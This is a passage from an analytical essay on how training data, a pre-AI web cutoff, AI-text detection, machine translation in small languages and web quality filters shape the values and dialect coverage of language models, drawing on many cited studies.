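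Comparing finished models cannot settle the matter, because a Chinese company's model differs from an American one in its sample answers, its raters and the rules its makers set, as well as in its pretraining text. A better test compares the same model before and after post-training, as Bladon and Bent (2026) did for seven models in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and had the models choose which side acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and reversed the question, so that a model that tends to choose the first option would not seem biased.

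Six of the seven models were close to neutral before post-training but not after it. In six of the seven, the change was in the direction one would expect from the maker's country. Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds on China to about 18 to 1 in China's favour, although its pretraining text was already largely Chinese.

The title overstates what the experiment shows. Six out of seven could happen by chance (a simple test gives p = 0.125), though a test that also counts the size of each change gives p = 0.03. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. The apparent neutrality of models that have only learned to continue text may also be misleading, as Bladon and Bent concede, because such a model may have a lean that a forced choice does not reveal. We can also infer little about a model's views on marriage from which side it favours in an airspace dispute.

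Other before-and-after comparisons show that post-training changes values, but not always in the same way. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined cases where a person's own preference conflicts with a cultural norm. Post-training made Llama more likely to side with the preference and Qwen slightly more likely to, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to side with the norm. Earlier, Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised to find that it had no strong effect on which countries' views their model's answers resembled.

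The clearest evidence that skewed data produce skewed answers comes from an experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. Models that had not yet been fine-tuned were trained on eleven versions of the data, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. On questions that the training data covered, the models exaggerated the majority, so a model trained on 70% Democratic answers would side with Democrats more than 70% of the time. On other questions they leaned the same way but less strongly. When the models reasoned before answering, they still followed the mixture, but the exaggeration largely disappeared.

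This experiment isolates the data as the cause, but only for post-training on thousands of explicit answers to opinion questions. A pre-AI web archive affects pretraining, where opinions are scattered through recipes, match reports and other text. The evidence for that stage is only indirect. Dodge and colleagues gave 294,000 questions comparing people of different ethnicities to a model trained on C4, and its answers favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera. So the mix of sources does change the attitudes in a model's training text, and Tice and colleagues showed, by removing pages about AI, that the effects of such changes can survive later training. Answering the question directly would require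 training two models from scratch on text that differed only in where its writers lived, which none of these studies did.

The language of the question can also affect how closely a model's answers match a country's views. In 2023 Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and the model's answers stayed closest to those of Western countries. But in 2025 Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that asking in a country's own language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found that the local language made Claude more collectivist and Gemini more individualist, and made no difference to GPT-5.4. Telling a model which country to answer for improved the match for more than 70% of countries in a study summarised in *Measuring the Machine* (2026), but it can also produce caricature. When asked to answer as a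 Russian would, Durmus and colleagues' model gave a 74% probability to sex between unmarried adults being morally unacceptable, while only about 31% of Russians say it is.

These effects suggest that a model may have learned views it does not express by default. Better prompts or post-training may fix this for a group with plenty of text in the archive, but a prompt can do much less for people with 27 pages in a sample of 175,000.

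### What a cutoff does to the skew

C4, which dates from 2019, already leaned towards American pages before anyone proposed keeping AI text out of training data. A cutoff did not create these imbalances, but it does stop newer pages from changing the proportions. Whether that is a loss depends on what the newer pages are like.

One study suggests that models reflect the views of the period their data comes from. Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with the last three rounds of the World Values Survey, and both models fitted the most recent round best. Models that learned mostly from recent text and raters would be expected to do so, and models limited to an old archive would probably fit the views of an earlier public. But the most recent round ran from 2017 to 2022, so text from before the cutoff could have produced the same result. The comparison also included only countries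 that the models already matched well.

Newer models match more countries better, though not equally. With questions in English, GPT-3.5 scored 0.78 for its match with China and 0.80 with Germany, while GPT-5 scored 0.83 and 0.88. The gap between the two countries grew from about 0.02 to 0.05. With questions in Chinese and German, GPT-5's gap was only 0.02. GPT-5 learned from newer text than GPT-3.5, but the models differ in so many other ways that we can't tell from these figures what the newer text contributed.

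Newer text could also make the skew worse, because AI writes some of it and has its own lean. Liu, Xu and colleagues gave models a political lean and then trained smaller models on their output, leaving out anything that asked for an opinion. The smaller models acquired the lean anyway. The effect is probably weaker for web pages, which are more varied than the output of a single model, but a developer could not prevent it just by removing AI-written opinion pieces.

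To see how the two influences compete, suppose, using invented numbers, that American views have 50% of the weight in the old archive, 40% in what people have written since, and 60% in what AI writes, because models exaggerate the majority in their data. If AI writes a quarter of the newer text, American views have 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 45% of the weight in it, so adding it makes the collection less American. If AI writes half, the figure is 50% and adding the newer text doesn't change the balance. If AI writes more than half, the newer text is more American than the archive, and the cutoff keeps it out. AI's true share of new pages is uncertain but probably above a quarter, so adding newer text could make a real collection either more or less American.

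AI could also shift people's views toward its own lean. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this on American voters in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. When they told a model to argue for one side of a policy issue, voters' attitudes moved by more than 10 percentage points compared with ordinary conversations. When the model had no such instructions, they found no effect and could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful. That weakens the worry about ordinary use, although years of conversations may have an effect that a short experiment does not.

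Defenders of a cutoff can reasonably reply that developers can correct the archive's lean afterwards. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiment, a second round of fine-tuning on a balanced set of answers brought even the most one-sided models back to roughly equal agreement with both parties. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers worked less well. A balanced set barely moved those models, and only data dominated by the other side brought them back. So a skewed archive need not produce a skewed model if developers have balanced answers to train on. The researchers had them because Pew had already asked both parties the same questions. For the English speakers of Nigeria or Pakistan, a developer would have to rely on the few existing surveys or survey people now, and a strict cutoff on value data would exclude the new answers.

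## Languages and populations that grew online after 2022

An estimated 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. ITU's *Measuring Digital Development* (2021) estimated that 4.9 billion people were online in 2021, but the series as revised in November 2025 gives 5.1 billion. Mr Branding's *Digital Growth Continues but Leaves the Poorest Far Behind* (2025) reprints the revised series in a blog post that discloses the use of generative AI tools, so a strict rule against AI-assisted text would exclude that table. By the revised figures, the online population has grown by about 1.2 billion since 2021 and by 0.9 billion since 2022. Nearly a fifth of today's users therefore came online after the end of 2021, the earlier of the two usual cutoff dates. Population growth accounts for perhaps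 0.2 billion of the 1.2 billion increase, and wider access accounts for the rest.

### Where the new users live

High-income countries had little room to grow, since 93% of their people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. A year earlier, ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) gave 23% for low-income countries. Most of that jump probably comes from better data or from changes in which countries count as low-income. The number of users in the least developed countries, a similar group, was growing by about 7% a year, which would have raised 23% only to about 25%.

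In 2025, between 88% and 93% of people were online in Europe, the Americas and the former Soviet countries of the Commonwealth of Independent States. The figure was 77% in Asia and the Pacific, 70% in the Arab states and 36% in Africa. Most newcomers must therefore live in Asia and Africa. ITU's regional figures do not divide users by language, so we can only infer which languages newcomers speak from where they live. These probably include Hindi, Bengali, Urdu, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, along with hundreds of smaller languages, though many newcomers write to strangers in English, French or Arabic.

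Even in the places where internet use grew fastest, new users don't represent the whole population. The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population* reports that 55% of Africans in towns and cities were online in 2025, against 21% in the countryside. The older estimates put internet use in low-income countries at 29% of men and 18% of women. A web crawl from either 2021 or 2026 would miss most rural African women. About 2 billion people remain offline, so their writing would be missing from a web archive of any date.

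### Online, but not on the public web

People can come online without adding to the text that models learn from, for example by getting a phone and joining a family group chat. ITU's data on skills suggest that this is common. In most countries with data, at least three-quarters of internet users have basic communication skills, but skills in creating content vary widely. Cost matters too. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income. A mobile broadband subscription in a low-income country carries 3.4 gigabytes of data a month, compared with 20 in a high-income country.

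Much of what these users write is inaccessible to web crawlers. The Common Crawl archive cannot collect anything behind a login, inside an app, or on a site that blocks crawlers, which excludes most of the large social media platforms. WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so outsiders cannot read them or count how many are in Hausa. Voice notes and videos produce no text unless someone transcribes them.

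Judging by the language mix of Common Crawl, the newcomers have changed the public web little. Visokay and colleagues recorded the languages of the pages they sampled to measure the spread of AI text. Between January 2019 and August 2026, the share of pages with no English rose from 35.8% to 37.3%, while the share entirely in English fell from 39.0% to 35.9%. Over roughly the same years, the number of internet users grew by half. The comparison is crude because it groups Japanese and German with Hausa, and because the archive's choice of sites affects the result. But if the new users had been publishing in their own languages at close to the rate of existing users, the change should have been larger.

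This weakens one argument against a cutoff. Suppose the 1.2 billion newcomers differ from other internet users by 20 points on some question. Leaving them out would then shift the estimate for all users by almost 4 points, far more than the 1.1 points that contamination might cause on the figures used earlier. But a newer crawl would remove that error only if the newcomers write public pages, or if the few who do are similar to the rest. The second condition is doubtful, since someone in rural Bihar who keeps a blog is probably more educated than the neighbours. A cutoff therefore excludes public writing by only a few of these people, though it also excludes anyone who starts later.

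### How much new text is AI-written, by language

The value of newer text from any language or population depends on how much of it AI has written. Visokay and colleagues give the best estimates so far of that share. They sampled websites from each of 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026, then sampled pages from each site, for a total of 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 sites. They oversampled sites that other important sites link to, because these are rare, then reweighted the results to match the whole archive. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of text, so the estimates do not cover short posts and comments.

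An AI-text detector makes two kinds of mistake, and the raw share of pages it flags includes both. It flags some human pages and misses some AI pages. If both error rates are known, the correction in its simplest form is

AI share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In tests on pages entirely in English, the main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of human text and caught about 72% of fully AI-generated text. If it flagged 27% of such pages, the corrected share of AI-generated pages would be (27 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), or 33%. The researchers' statistical model also estimates the error rates separately for different kinds of pages, allows them to shift after 2021, and carries the uncertainty into the final figures.

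The false-positive rates come from the 30 snapshots taken before 2022, on the assumption that almost any flag there was a mistake. A stronger commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from those years, which supports this assumption. The detection rates come from collections of text already known to be AI-written. A second detector, which scored only pages with some English, did little better than chance on real web pages, so even the English estimates depend mainly on one detector.

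The overall estimate for August 2026 is about 24%, with a range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share was 32.8% on English-only pages and 17.0% on pages with no English. The gap was under one percentage point in early 2023 and has widened since. From January 2025, the English share rose by 10.8 points a year and the non-English share by 4.8. Differences in page length or site type do not explain the gap.

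The non-English figure is much less secure than the English one. In tests, the detector caught only 36.3% of non-English AI text. The test texts came from 2023 models and included Chinese, German, Russian and Italian but not French, Spanish or Japanese, and 55.5% of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages with no test texts. Because false positives are close to zero, an estimate of 17% means that the detector flagged only about 6% of pages, and the rest is a correction for AI text it missed. The true share would be about 12% if the detector catches half of the AI text in other languages, and about 31% if it catches a fifth. For the non-English share to equal the English one, the detection rate would have to be about 19%, roughly half the measured rate. A rate that low seems unlikely for all the other languages together but quite possible for any one of them.

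If the averages are right, contamination is a weaker reason for a cutoff in other languages than in English. If AI shifts the views in a text by 4.5 points, as assumed earlier, contamination would distort an estimate from English pages by 1.5 points and one from non-English pages by 0.8 points. A developer who wanted a cutoff could reasonably set a later date for Portuguese than for English. The proposal does not require one date for every language, although people usually describe it that way.

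### Whose pages a purge would remove

A developer might keep newer crawls and remove the pages with AI text, instead of discarding everything after a date. Removing them with a perfect detector would reduce the collection's share of English pages. The last column of the table follows from Visokay and colleagues' estimates, assuming the few pages of unknown language resemble the non-English ones.

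| Language of page | Share of all pages, August 2026 | Pages with AI text | Share of all pages after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 35.9% | 32.8% | 31.6% |
| English and another language | 25.0% | 20.2% | 26.1% |
| No English | 37.3% | 17.0% | 40.5% |

So removing all AI text, and nothing else, would reduce the web's bias towards English slightly more than seven years of new users did. This favours a restriction, provided it filters out AI text rather than excluding everything after a certain date. The figures cannot show the effect on people in India or Nigeria who write in English, because the first row groups them with everyone else who does.

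Small websites would lose the most if pages with AI text were removed, since AI text is more than twice as common on the least-linked 90% of sites as on the few hundred most-linked ones. The most-linked group includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, while the lowest groups include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a German hair salon, a dog-walking service in Louisville and an Elks Lodge in Florida. AI text appeared on 29.5% of .com pages, compared with about 6% of pages from American universities and government bodies. The remaining web would be only somewhat more institutional, because the least-linked 90% of sites hold about two-fifths of all pages now and would still hold about 38% after the removal. A model would probably learn little about right and wrong from a hair salon's opening hours, so the loss would matter more for personal sites and local groups, which are in the same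 part of the web.

Real detectors also remove human writing, and they do so unevenly. On snapshots from before 2022, the main detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language, more than six times its rate for English-only pages. These errors cluster on particular sites, which suggests that page templates trigger some of them. A statistical correction can account for the errors when estimating a total, but not when deciding which pages to keep, because nobody knows which flags are false. Deleting every flagged page would therefore discard more than a quarter of human-written bilingual pages.

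The commercial detector would avoid nearly all of that damage, judging by its 2 flags in 20,100. But it charges by the word, which is a serious obstacle for a collection of billions of pages, and it missed about 29% of the non-English AI text in the tests. A low average error rate also does little to establish whether a particular writer used AI. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The writer denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues cite the case as a warning against treating a detector's score as proof.

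### Machine translation in small languages

An average over all non-English pages mostly reflects large languages such as Russian, Spanish and Japanese. But in a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text however many people speak it, much of the new text may be machine-translated.

Millions of people in Benin and neighbouring countries speak Fon. The 2024 article *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages* reports that Bonaventure Dossou, whose mother speaks Fon, learned that a popular AI model had described it as "a fictional language". The article's writer got the same result. A model that has seen almost no Fon can't learn what Fon speakers value from their own words. Machine translation is a poor substitute for learning values, because an English article machine-translated into Fon contains the opinions of whoever wrote the English.

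In the earlier formula, d is the amount by which AI shifts the views in a text. When Fon text is translated from English, d is the whole difference between the views of English-speaking writers and those of Fon speakers, rather than a slight change of emphasis. If the two groups differ by 20 points on some question and half of the Fon text is translated, the estimate is off by 10 points.

Machine translation also spread long before ChatGPT. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) studied 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, taken from older web crawls and matched with their translations. Of these, 57% appeared in at least three languages, and the more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse the translations tended to be. They concluded that machines had produced a large share of all web text in lower-resource languages, much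 of it translated in bulk from low-quality English pages to earn advertising money. A cutoff at the end of 2021 keeps all of these pages, and Visokay and colleagues' method also misses them because it treats text from before 2022 as human.

Wikipedias in small languages are a particular concern because, for some of these languages, they are among the largest collections of text online. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), Jacob Judah's investigation for MIT Technology Review, reports that volunteers on the editions in four African languages estimated that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. In Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, the magazine's own audit found that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained uncorrected machine translation. The volunteers' figures are estimates,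 but they come from people who can read the articles, and no detector in Visokay and colleagues' study was a reliable substitute.

Bad translations have effects beyond the encyclopedia because developers train translation programs on these articles. People then use the programs to write more articles, and the next program learns from those. A cutoff is supposed to break this feedback loop. In a small language, very little text can start the loop because there is so little other text to dilute the errors.

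Large Wikipedia editions have the same problem but more editors to deal with it. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes how a non-profit, the Open Knowledge Association, paid translators to produce articles with chatbots. The association offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles weekly, though its founder says there was no fixed quota. A volunteer editor, Ilyas Lebleu, checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and unsourced sentences. In an article on the 1879 French Senate election, whole paragraphs cited unrelated material. Editors then agreed to block any of these translators who made another error after four warnings within six months. They also agreed that a blocked translator's work could be deleted unless another editor vouched for it. An edition with two or three active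 editors could hardly enforce these rules.

### The case of Greenlandic

About 57,000 people of all ages speak Greenlandic, or Kalaallisut. Most of Greenland's population uses it every day, and teenagers text in it. If each speaker sent only 20 words a day in messages, they would write more than a million words daily that crawlers would not collect.

The Greenlandic Wikipedia, by contrast, had some 1,500 articles after nearly twenty years, totaling tens of thousands of words. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language, took charge of it around 2021 and found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of it. According to Judah, Wehr guessed that only one or two Greenlanders had ever contributed. A growing number of articles seemed to come from machine translators, and one gave the population of Canada as 41. Wehr deleted most of the edition, but poor machine-made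 articles kept appearing, and in 2025 Wikipedia's language committee accepted his request to close it.

Newer AI has improved translation from Greenlandic more than translation into it. When Greenland's public broadcaster, KNR, had ChatGPT translate two Greenlandic texts into Danish, its editor-in-chief was impressed by how well even the long sentences came out, Polar Journal reported. Most of the faults occurred in translation into Greenlandic, the direction used to fill a Greenlandic Wikipedia. The same tool may therefore help Greenlanders' opinions reach Danish readers while adding bad Greenlandic to the web, and a rule that excludes all AI translation would block both.

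A date cutoff works badly for Greenlandic. A crawl from early 2021 would probably contain the articles that Wehr later deleted, so a developer who trusted it as clean human text would keep their errors. A crawl from 2026 would avoid many of those articles but might pick up newer machine translations from elsewhere. The news media and government documents, which commonly appear in both Greenlandic and Danish, have better Greenlandic text. This text is trustworthy because of where it comes from, whatever its date. However, officials and journalists are a narrow group from which to learn what 57,000 people think is right.

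### Freezing a small corpus

For a language with more human writing than Greenlandic, a cutoff protects quality. A hypothetical language might have 1,000 good pages at the end of 2021. Since then, its speakers have written 200 more, and machines have translated 4,000 into it. A developer who takes everything gets 5,200 pages, 77% of them translations, and a model trained on them would learn mainly broken grammar and other people's opinions. With a cutoff, the developer gets the 1,000 good pages but loses the 200 new ones.

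Nobody would notice a loss of that proportion in English, since the remaining text would still be enormous. Here the 200 pages are a sixth of all human writing in the language, and the loss grows as more speakers come online and start to write. The remaining 1,000 pages also have to represent everyone who speaks the language. If 30 people wrote most of them, as might well happen when a few enthusiasts or a Bible translation project started early, reweighting can do little to make them representative.

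A small corpus has the advantage that someone can read all of it. At two minutes a page, a fluent speaker could sort the 4,200 newer pages in 140 hours, or about a month of full-time work. This would separate the 200 human pages from the translations, and the reader could also remove any bad pages from before 2022. The reader would have to judge whether a fellow speaker wrote each page or at least endorses it. A text that someone drafted in French, machine-translated and carefully corrected might deserve to stay. Nobody could do this for the hundreds of millions of English pages in a single crawl, where filtering by date or with a detector may be the only practical option.

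The developers who most need such a reader are often the least likely to have one. Visokay and colleagues had the commercial detector's support and test material in nine languages, but still had to report a single combined figure for all languages other than English. Until someone tests detectors on Hausa or Fon, or pays speakers to read the pages, a developer can't tell whether a cutoff in those languages removes mostly machine translation or mostly text by new writers.

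## Tests of web quality filters on dialect and minority identities

Developers throw away most of what a web crawl collects. DCLM-Baseline, a large English training set, keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl, as Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) note in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. Much of the discarded text is spam, boilerplate or in other languages. But filters also discard pages because of the writer's dialect or the people a page mentions, whether or not the data is limited to pre-AI text.

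### How the filters work

Four common kinds of filter could each remove this invented sentence in African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use: "My cousin gay, he be teaching sex ed, and ain't nobody at church mad about it." In AAL grammar, a speaker can leave out "is", and "be" marks something a person does regularly. The sentence reports a moral attitude, which value data should contain.

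A word blocklist removes every page that contains a listed word. The list used for C4 was originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes "sex," so the filter removed any page with that word, regardless of the page's other content.

A toxicity classifier learns from online comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. It then scores each text from 0 to 1, and developers drop texts that score above a threshold. The word "gay" can raise the score of a friendly sentence because it is common in abusive comments, and dialect can raise a text's score too. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which scores from Perspective, a popular classifier, matched the attitudes of raters who tended to find African American dialects more toxic.

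A quality classifier learns to distinguish text that developers consider good from random web pages. For GPT-3, the good text was Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a newer training set, learned from a language model's ratings of how educational each page was. Either classifier could give the invented sentence a low score because it doesn't resemble an encyclopedia or a textbook.

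Perplexity filters use a small language model, often one trained on Wikipedia, to measure how unpredictable a text is. If the model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A language model trained on Wikipedia gives "is" or "was" a much higher probability than "be" after "he". If it rates "be" a thousand times less likely, that one word doubles the perplexity of a ten-word sentence, and three such words multiply it by eight. Developers may then keep only the third of pages with the lowest perplexity. Ziems and colleagues point out that this kind of filter keeps text that resembles its model's training data.

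### Tests from 2021 to 2024

In 2021 Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places they were sent from. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned. This cut the ratio of African American to White-aligned pages by almost two-fifths. Developers usually run several filters in a row. Three equally uneven filters would cut the ratio to less than a quarter of its original value if they acted independently, although a page that fails one filter probably tends to fail others too.

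Only 31% of the removed pages were in groups that were largely sexual, while other groups concerned medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay". Most of these removals were of the kind the list's users wanted. But some of the harmless pages were about same-sex marriage, and a model of human values needs data on what people think about it.

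Gururangan and colleagues tested a copy of GPT-3's quality classifier on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, better-educated and more urban places scored higher, but each effect was modest. The average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. Together, the school and neighbourhood measures explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

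Subject and style affected scores more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. People often state moral views in the first person, so this penalty could remove data about values from every group. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, so a high score did not indicate accuracy.

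In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on adults' websites. They collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million sites, extracted what the owners wrote about their work and location, and ran the filters on another page from each site. If developers removed the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, a filter that treated every group alike would remove 10% of each group's pages. At that cutoff, a classifier trained to prefer Wikipedia would remove 21% of wedding planners' pages and about 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma". A classifier trained to prefer pages linked from Reddit favoured game developers and data scientists. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five classifier and perplexity measures of quality.

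But the study also found that almost every filter favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, even on the same topic. Business sites have more product lists and repetition. The preference for individuals is reassuring for value data, since a person's blog probably contains more opinions than a shop's catalogue. The language filters were less even-handed, and one was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed languages, and others were in English but full of names that the software mistook for another language. Lucy and colleagues did not try to measure race or gender, which few people mention on such pages.

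### African American Language in training corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 public corpora for AAL with the same dialect model that Dodge and colleagues had used. Among the general corpora, the share of documents the model identified as AAL ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to about 0.18% in the very lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. The share was 0.03% in FineWeb, but 0.0009% (15,907 of 1.8 billion documents) in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

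The shares of AAL are tiny, even allowing for reasons they would be lower than the Black share of the US population, roughly one in eight. Many African Americans don't speak AAL, those who do often write differently at work, and much of the English web comes from other countries.

They are also too high as estimates of AAL, because the dialect model often misidentifies other text as AAL. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 texts, most of them from C4. They found AAL features in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in 23.0% of those above 0.9, so the model was least accurate where it gave the highest probabilities. Many of the misidentified texts were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Weighting the probability bands by their size in C4 gives an overall accuracy of about 42%. The count may also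 miss AAL that the model did not detect, and nobody has measured how much.

Some of the texts with AAL features were not by AAL speakers. The readers thought that a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of those in the filtered version of C4, and most of that 51% did not look human-written. Others were companies' social media posts or forum users' imitations. At least 12% of the C4 documents that the dialect model picked out shared passages with hip hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but a poor guide to how people talk about their families or neighbours. C4 dates from 2019, so a cutoff at the end of 2021 would keep all of this.

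Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters on documents that the dialect model had classified with high confidence, half as AAL and half as White Mainstream English, the variety common in schools and newspapers. Thirteen of the filters, including language filters and toxicity classifiers, gave AAL lower average scores, which makes them more likely to remove it. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text, so favoring text like Wikipedia does not always put AAL at a disadvantage.

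The test used documents with an AAL probability of at least 0.8, but readers of C4 had found AAL in less than a third of texts in that range. If the test documents, which came from RedPajama-v2, are similar, the 13 filters may partly have been rejecting lists of rappers' names. The same doubt applies to the 42% removal rate in the 2021 study. A further test avoided this problem by using recorded conversations with AAL speakers, tweets and lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations higher than the other two sources. This suggests that filters penalize lyrics and online slang more than everyday AAL, but the test included no comparable conversations in mainstream English, and transcripts like these are rare on the web.

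*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) connects this scarcity with how finished models treat AAL speakers. It cites evidence that reward models, which predict which answers raters will prefer, are on average 4% less accurate on AAL texts. It also cites a study in which models expressed fairly positive stereotypes of African Americans when a text named the group, but negative judgments when only the dialect implied it. Scarce training text is a plausible cause of both results, but so is prejudiced text, and nobody has trained two models that differ only in how much AAL a filter let through.

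### Text by a group and text about it

The dialect tests are an imperfect way to find text by a group, while tests that search for names or identity terms find text about a group. A filter for identity terms would not flag a transgender woman's recipe for lentil soup. It might flag a hostile article about her, but removing that article would leave out none of her opinions. Only the loss of text by a group causes coverage error in the sense used earlier. Losing text about a group mainly affects what a model learns about the group from others, though people also write about themselves.

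In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on text about well-known people. They searched samples of Common Crawl for names, looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted the mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
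|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (used for C4) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list (slurs) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
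| Quality classifier, Reddit links | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Most of the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, though Perspective removed both at nearly the same rate. Pornography explains part of this difference, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed. The quality classifiers removed far more text overall and affected men more. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering. By the table's figures, the Shutterstock list would lower that to 21.2%, and the Reddit-based classifier would raise it to 24.7%. The imbalance in the source is much larger than any imbalance the filters add.

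Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters and three guardrails (programs that check the requests and answers of a finished model) on sentences from a 2024 web crawl. They compared how often each system flagged mentions of different genders and world regions. One filter, the Shutterstock list, flagged 76.8% of transgender mentions and 48.5% of cisgender ones. Another, Hatebase, flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7%), and the rates for the other two filters barely differed. All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often, at about 1.5 to 1.8 times the cisgender rate. The paper's conclusion that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups therefore does not hold for transgender mentions in three of the four filters.

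The researchers calculated these percentages only among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the figures do not show that the Shutterstock list removes three-quarters of all mentions of transgender people. Suppose that a crawl contains 1,000 sentences mentioning transgender people and 1,000 mentioning cisgender people. If at least one filter flags 50 of each, the published rates mean that the list removes about 38 of the transgender mentions and 24 of the cisgender ones. If at least one filter flags only 20 of the transgender mentions but still 50 of the cisgender ones, the same rates mean that the list removes about 15 transgender mentions, fewer than the 24 cisgender ones.

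The results for regions have the same limitation. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of Central American mentions, and one guardrail flagged 95.9%, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%. Rates so close to 100% suggest that many of the sentences were near-copies, perhaps of a single advertisement, so they are probably weak evidence of how filters treat ordinary writing about Guatemala or Honduras.

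Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. Some removals were plainly mistakes. For instance, the Dolma classifier flagged a description of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. But the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are likely to be the doubtful cases. The share worth keeping could be well below 88.5% in a random sample of flagged sentences.

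The two annotators cannot represent the groups concerned, and they agreed only moderately after allowing for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement). In 41 cases an annotator wanted to remove text that treated sex workers as merchandise, but in 22 an annotator wanted to keep such text so that sex workers would remain visible. The most common reasons for keeping a sentence were that it contained practical information (76 cases) or a political viewpoint (54). One of the political sentences accused Democrats of using asylum to bring in foreigners for votes. No filter flagged it, but all three guardrails did, so a model can learn an opinion in pretraining and still be unable to express it.

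### The case for filtering

Filters generally make models better for the same amount of computing. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 mid-sized models on different versions of the same corpora. Removing low-quality text improved performance on most tasks, even though it left less training data. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), further training on filtered Romanian web text consistently gave better results than training on unfiltered text, which matters for languages with much less text than English.

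Filters can also protect the groups whose text they remove. According to Longpre and colleagues, models trained on data with less toxic text wrote less abuse, but were worse at recognising abuse and at answering questions on varied subjects. In *Data Caricatures*, native speakers judged 24.5% of the AAL texts in filtered C4 to be stereotyping, and a higher share in the version without the blocklist. They agreed on what counted as a stereotype no more often than chance, so the exact figure is unreliable, but keeping more text with AAL features isn't the same as representing AAL speakers better.

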